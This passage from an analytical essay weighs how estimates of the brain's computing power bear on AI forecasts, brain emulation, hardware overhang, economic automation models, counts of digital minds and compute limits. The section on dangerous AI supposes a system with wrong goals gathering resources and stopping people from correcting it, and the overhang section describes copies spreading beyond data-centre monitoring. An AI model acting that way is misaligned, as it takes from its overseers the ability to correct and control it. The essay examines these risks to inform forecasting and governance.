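Movement is harder still for machines. No robot can yet do ordinary household jobs, such as finding the cups in an unfamiliar kitchen and making tea, as reliably as people do.

### Were the forecasters or their critics right?

Moravec predicted the price of hardware very well, but his account of progress implied a different order of abilities from the one we have seen. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he expected robots to match lizards around 2010, mice around 2020, monkeys around 2030 and people around 2040. Instead, machines have become very good at mathematics and programming before they can see and move as reliably as a mouse. Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2021 that if enough hardware made it easy to match a brain, supercomputers should already have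 done better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

But Moravec's paradox accounts for some of this, since perception and movement have had far longer to evolve than abstract reasoning. Language models also learned from a great deal of human writing, and no comparable record exists of the forces and sensations involved in using a body. Neither explanation involves a shortage of operations per second.

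The critics were right that no one could tell from a brain estimate which abilities would arrive first or how to build them. Supercomputers passed 10^13 operations per second, Moravec's earlier brain estimate, by the early 2000s, and nothing like human-level AI followed. In his 1988 book, Moravec had expected it around 2010.

But people who used the figures to argue that human-level AI was decades away made better predictions than those who thought it was centuries away or impossible. When Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, many researchers considered the date absurd. Allen and Greaves expected people to still be wondering at the end of this century whether the singularity was near. They may be right about the singularity, but they were sceptical because they thought the software couldn't be written without a detailed science of the mind, and that has already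 proved wrong.

The forecasters' success came more from the trend in computing than from their estimates of the brain. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only about a year, and a 10,000-fold error by about four. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible of Cotra's anchors barely changes her model's result. A forecaster with a poor estimate of the brain could still have predicted the date well, as long as they were right that more compute would keep making machines more capable.

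### Copying a brain instead

Whole brain emulation would copy the brain's own wiring, so researchers would not have to invent the software. If speed were the main obstacle, they would have emulated the smallest brains long ago. Cotra estimates that a nematode worm's brain performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, which computers of the 1950s could approach. The detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model, at 1,200 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, needs only about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s for the worm's 302 neurons. An RTX 5080 can do the arithmetic for over 200,000 such simulations at once.

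Yet the worm has been difficult to copy. The map of its connections shows which neurons touch, but not how strong each synapse is or how each neuron responds to its inputs. It also omits the chemicals that spread between neurons and change how the circuit behaves. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published a detailed model of 136 of the worm's neurons, connected to a simulated body. The simulated worm wriggled towards food along a zigzag path, much as real worms do. Because the map lacked connection strengths, the researchers had to adjust them until the model's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The model reproduces only one kind of worm behaviour.

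In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used an earlier version of the map to build a simple model in which every neuron followed the same rule and differed only in its connections. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of the model's predictions about which neurons take part. The model ran on a laptop, but it had no body and could not learn. It could show how signals travel through some of the fly's circuits, but it could not do everything a living fly does.

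Speed does begin to matter when simulating a mouse's brain. In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a mouse's whole cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The simulation still ran more slowly than a living brain. No one had a complete wiring map of a mouse's cortex, so the team generated the connections from statistics about how different types of neuron usually connect. The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue at the time, from the MICrONS project, covered one cubic millimetre and about 500 million synapses. A faster computer would have run the same simulation in less time, but the result still would not have been a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

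Even storing the images of a whole human brain would be a large project. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex that took up 1.4 million gigabytes. At Moravec's figure of 1,500 cubic centimetres, a whole brain is 1.5 million times as large, so its images would fill about 2 × 10^12 gigabytes. Researchers would still have to trace every connection and work out, from the images or other measurements, how strongly each synapse acts.

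## What do arguments about dangerous AI lose if the critics are right?

Most arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous don't depend on estimates of the brain's computing power or on the idea that human intelligence is general. The usual argument is that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals on their own and outperform people at most tasks. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computers and influence, so a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to acquire them and to stop people from correcting it. If it were much better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, it might succeed.

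MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), bases its warning on the speed of recent progress and on the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Both reasons would be just as strong whether the brain performed 10^13 or 10^21 operations per second.

Other arguments mention people but depend very little on the comparison. One is that human intelligence exists, so the laws of physics must allow it. Another is that people came to dominate other animals by learning a wide range of skills, and machines that learn an even wider range could come to dominate people. This second argument assumes that people are general in practice, but only to the extent that even Goldfeder's group accepts.

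The claim that the brain is universal in principle supports people who are not worried about AI more than those who are. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be understood, so a machine could surpass them only in speed and memory. If the critics of universality are right, this argument is less reassuring.

Three kinds of argument require an estimate of the brain's computations per second, or a substitute for one: forecasts such as Cotra's biological anchors, the argument from hardware overhang, and calculations of how many AI workers or minds the world's chips could run.

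### Kelly's case against superhuman AI

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) tried to dismiss the danger by denying that intelligence can be measured on a single scale and that human minds are general-purpose. He argued that people who fear a takeover by superhuman AI assume five things without evidence: that AI is already getting smarter exponentially, that it will become general-purpose like human intelligence, that silicon can reproduce human thought, that intelligence can grow without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

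Kelly sees intelligence as a mixture of many abilities, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and several kinds of memory, and the mixture differs between species. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Machines as a group can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and he expects the same of AI.

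Kelly also argues that human intelligence is one very specific type, which evolved to keep our species alive. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, so he expects that a mind that does everything would do each job worse than a specialist.

He anticipates the reply that all universal computers are equivalent. He correctly points out that they are equivalent only with unlimited time and memory, and that in real life a slow answer may be useless. But he then claims that only something like living brain tissue could think in a very human way in real time. That doesn't follow, because a silicon machine may run the same program faster than brain tissue does.

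### Enough ability to be dangerous

AI could still be dangerous even if Kelly is right about most of this. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, concedes that no mind can solve every problem and that a machine may never imitate human thought efficiently. But it argues that the danger comes from skill at predicting and influencing the actual world. A machine that was far better than people at enough of the relevant tasks could achieve its goals despite human opposition, even if it was worse than them at others and whether or not we called it more intelligent.

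We can also compare two minds without ranking them on a single scale. If one is better at every skill that matters in a particular contest, it has the advantage however we weigh the skills.

Kelly asks why human intelligence couldn't already be close to the maximum. The blog post answers that many human limits come from biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain has to run on little energy and shed its heat, and neurons much smaller than ours would misfire at random. These limits don't apply to a data centre. Humans also evolved to be liked by their group, which sometimes conflicts with reasoning well.

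Hoel objects that improving one mental ability usually harms another. Some such trade-offs must exist, but people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which would be surprising if most abilities were in conflict. Software can also switch between specialised methods as a task requires.

Goldfeder and colleagues' position shows that the danger depends little on whether human intelligence is general. They deny that it is general "in any meaningful way", yet they want researchers to build systems that can learn to outperform people at any human task. They argue that AI doesn't have to be general to be extremely useful, since people are useful without being general. By the same reasoning, AI doesn't have to be general to be harmful. They also suggest that engineers could combine specialized systems into larger ones. A system that combined specialized hacking, persuasion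 and planning could be dangerous even if no single part were general.

The critics weaken arguments about dangerous AI more when they argue that *machines* will be narrow. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality. He wants developers of such systems to face the strictest legal liability. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define strong generality as a wide range of uses, including tasks the system was not specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. GPT-4 meets this definition, but AlphaFold, which matches experts at its own task, does not.

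If specialized systems like AlphaFold reliably outperformed general ones at a lower cost, companies would have less reason to build the kind of system Aguirre fears most. So far, though, the leading AI companies have concentrated on general models, because one model can serve many customers and learn from what different tasks have in common.

Kelly's point about separate abilities also counts against the idea that AI will overtake people at a single moment. Machines became superhuman at chess decades before they could hold a conversation. A forecast for "human-level AI" may therefore be a poor guide to when a particular dangerous ability will arrive. People could get some warning if the first dangerous abilities are limited, but they could also be unprepared for a dangerous system that seems harmless because it still fails at easy tasks.

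His objection about exponential progress is weaker now than it was in 2017, when he could find no measure of AI ability that doubled at regular intervals. METR has since reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. This is only one kind of ability, but it is important for automating AI research.

Kelly is most persuasive about what he calls "thinkism", the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back. Cells take time to grow and age, so medical experiments take time too. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. The need for experiments is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could cure ageing or master fusion in a day, whether or not human minds are general. The argument is less reassuring about hacking or persuasion,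 where an attacker can try something and see the result within minutes.

### Hardware overhang

In the argument from hardware overhang, machines powerful enough for human-level AI are already cheap and common when somebody finds the right software. The developer could then run millions of copies straight away, or fewer copies at higher speed, without waiting for anyone to make more chips. Anyone who stole the program could run it too. The copies might also work on improving AI, so that one discovery soon led to others. Without an overhang, each new copy needs new chips, and people have more time to notice problems and respond.

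Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, written around 2009, raised this possibility using Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second. Its author thought that estimate could be ten times too high, so he put the requirement between 10^13 and 10^14. Hardware that fast would have cost $25,000 to $250,000 at the time, and he expected the price to fall to a few thousand dollars at most by 2020. At the price of a V100 in 2020, 10^13 operations per second cost about $1,000.

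He also pointed out that anyone worried about an overhang needs a lower bound on the computation required. Kurzweil had raised his figure to be cautious about dates, but a low figure is the cautious choice when considering an overhang, because existing computers could run more copies if each needed less computation.

The size of the overhang depends almost entirely on the figure. According to Derek Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Nvidia's B200 chip has a peak speed of 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That rating assumes the chip can skip half the arithmetic because the numbers are zero, so 2 × 10^15 is a fairer round figure. Shiller puts the total speed of the AI chips that the world produced in 2025 at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At $35,000 per chip, the results are:

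| FLOP/s needed to match one brain | Chips per copy | Cost of the chips for one copy | Copies that one year's chips could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1/200 | $175 | 1.3 billion |
| 10^15 | 1/2 | $17,500 | 13 million |
| 10^21 | 500,000 | $17.5 billion | 13 |

These numbers cover arithmetic only, and limits on memory and data movement could reduce the number of copies considerably.

At 10^13 computations per second, a new program could spread to ordinary computers, and governments would be unlikely to control it by monitoring data centres. At 10^15, most people couldn't afford to run a copy, but large companies could run a great many. One per cent of the year's chips would support 130,000 copies, more than twice the roughly 50,000 people Epoch AI assumes work in AI research. At 10^21, there would be no overhang. One copy would need about 500 megawatts, the output of a fairly large power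 station, and the number of copies could grow only as fast as companies built chips or improved the software.

The argument's weakest step is the assumption that the software will arrive suddenly and separately from the hardware. Supercomputers passed 10^13 operations per second in the early 2000s, and no sudden leap in AI followed. Researchers later developed much of their software by training models on larger and larger computers, so AI abilities grew along with the hardware.

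But training creates its own overhang. Finishing a training run as large as Grok 4's in 100 days takes chips that together perform about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies of the finished model. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the chips could run 60,000 copies. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token might need 10^13 FLOP/s per copy, in which case they could run 6 million.

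This version of the argument doesn't need a brain estimate, because developers can measure how much computing their model uses. Better software can also enlarge the overhang, since making a program ten times as efficient lets ten times as many copies run on the same chips. If brain estimates were worthless, people couldn't use them to predict the size of an overhang before the software exists. They would still have good reason to expect that whoever trains a very capable model will be able to run many copies of it.

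### Epoch AI's model of automation

Some economic forecasts also use brain estimates. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI could automate work and how the resulting growth could pay for more AI. It calculates the number of "digital workers" available for a task by dividing the computing power assigned to the task by the amount needed to replace one human worker.

For the easiest tasks, Epoch AI set the requirement at 10^15 FLOP per *year*, based on an early neural network that read handwritten digits. For the hardest, it started with Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per *second*, or about 3 × 10^22 per year. It raised this to 10^24 on the grounds that the brain is very efficient, and allowed for a hundredfold error in either direction. The requirements for other tasks rise exponentially between these two.

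Epoch AI assumes that an H100, an older Nvidia chip, performs 10^15 FLOP/s and costs $40,000. Replacing one worker at the hardest tasks would therefore take about 32 chips, worth $1.3 million. If those tasks needed a thousandth of the computation, the hardware would cost $1,300, and almost any employer could afford it. If they needed a thousand times more, it would cost $1.3 billion, and people would keep these jobs until computing became much cheaper. In either case, the cost of the easiest tasks would stay the same, and the cost of a task halfway along the scale would change by a factor of only about 30.

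The model assumes that different kinds of work depend on one another, so if machines do nearly everything else, the few hardest tasks that still need people can limit total output.

The brain estimate also affects the model through training, and this effect is larger. Epoch AI took its figure for the training compute needed to automate every task, 10^36.5 FLOP (with a range from 10^33 to 10^41), from Cotra's biological anchors. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, as it has recently, a thousandfold error in this figure would move the date of full automation by about three years. A thousandfold error in the brain estimate could have a larger effect, because in Cotra's main calculation a larger model also needs more training examples.

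Users of the model can replace any of these numbers with their own. The brain estimate is one of many such assumptions, though an important one for predictions about the last jobs to be automated.

### How many digital minds?

Shiller's report is about "digital minds", AI systems with traits that might make them deserve moral consideration, such as stable goals, a personality and flexible intelligence. If there were billions of them, people could mistreat them on an enormous scale or come under their influence.

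He estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. One is to predict how many people will want AI friends, assistants, workers and so on, which doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power. His median predictions add up to about 5 million digital minds in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2050.

The other is to divide the computing power available for digital minds by the amount that each one needs. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is one of several values that Shiller tries for the amount each mind needs. He also considers 10^14, because much of the brain controls the body and may not be necessary for a mind, and the computing used by two of Meta's language models. In his moderate scenario, the world's AI chips reach about 6 × 10^23 FLOP/s in 2030. If digital minds get 0.1% of that, the results are:

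| What one mind needs | FLOP/s | Minds running at once in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain, if Carlsmith's figure is 1,000 times too low | 10^18 | 620 |
| A human brain | 10^15 | 620,000 |
| The parts of a brain needed for thinking | 10^14 | 6 million |
| Llama-3 405B at 100 tokens per second | 8 × 10^13 | 8 million |
| Llama-2 7B at 100 tokens per second | 1.4 × 10^12 | 440 million |
| A human brain, if Carlsmith's figure is 1,000 times too high | 10^12 | 620 million |

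Shiller lists 8 × 10^14 for the larger Llama model, but his own rule of two operations per weight for each token gives 8 × 10^13, the figure used here.

If Carlsmith's figure were a thousand times too low and a mind needed 10^18 FLOP/s, brain-based estimates would allow far fewer digital minds. That would threaten Shiller's conclusion that computing power is unlikely to be the main limit on their number. But he thinks current AI models are a better guide than the brain, because future systems probably won't copy it. If he is right, errors in the brain estimate wouldn't change the predicted number of digital minds. The prediction would still be very uncertain, since the smaller Llama model allows over 50 times as many minds as the larger one.

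### Legal limits on computing

Some proposals would limit how much computing a developer may use to train or run AI. The main proposals justify these limits with reasons other than comparisons between machines and the brain. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points to scaling laws and warns that dangerous abilities may appear as training compute grows.

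MIRI's treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI set these limits well below the computing used to train today's leading models because those models may already be close to dangerous abilities, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. The paper says "nobody knows" how much computing it would take to train a superintelligence, and it doesn't use a brain estimate instead.

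The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP happens to equal what a brain would perform by the age of 32 at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. If somebody found a way to train machines as efficiently as people learn, the limit would be just high enough to produce the equivalent of an educated adult. If the brain estimate were a thousand times too high, that training would take only 10^21 FLOP, and the developer wouldn't need approval. If it were a thousand times too low, the training would take 10^27 FLOP, which is a thousand times the limit. Known training methods are much less efficient than human learning, so for now the limit is stricter than this comparison suggests.

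Aguirre proposes much higher limits, of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a system. He chose the training limit because it was more compute than any existing model had used in training, and expects governments to adjust it as they learn more. He supports neither limit with an estimate of the brain's computing power. He hopes the limits would prevent a runaway superintelligence, but doubts that they would prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption.

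A brain estimate can still help us judge what the running limit would allow. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, a system within the limit could do the work of 100,000 brains, provided its software were good enough. That number would rise to 100 million if a brain performs 10^12 FLOP/s, and fall to 100 if it performs 10^18.
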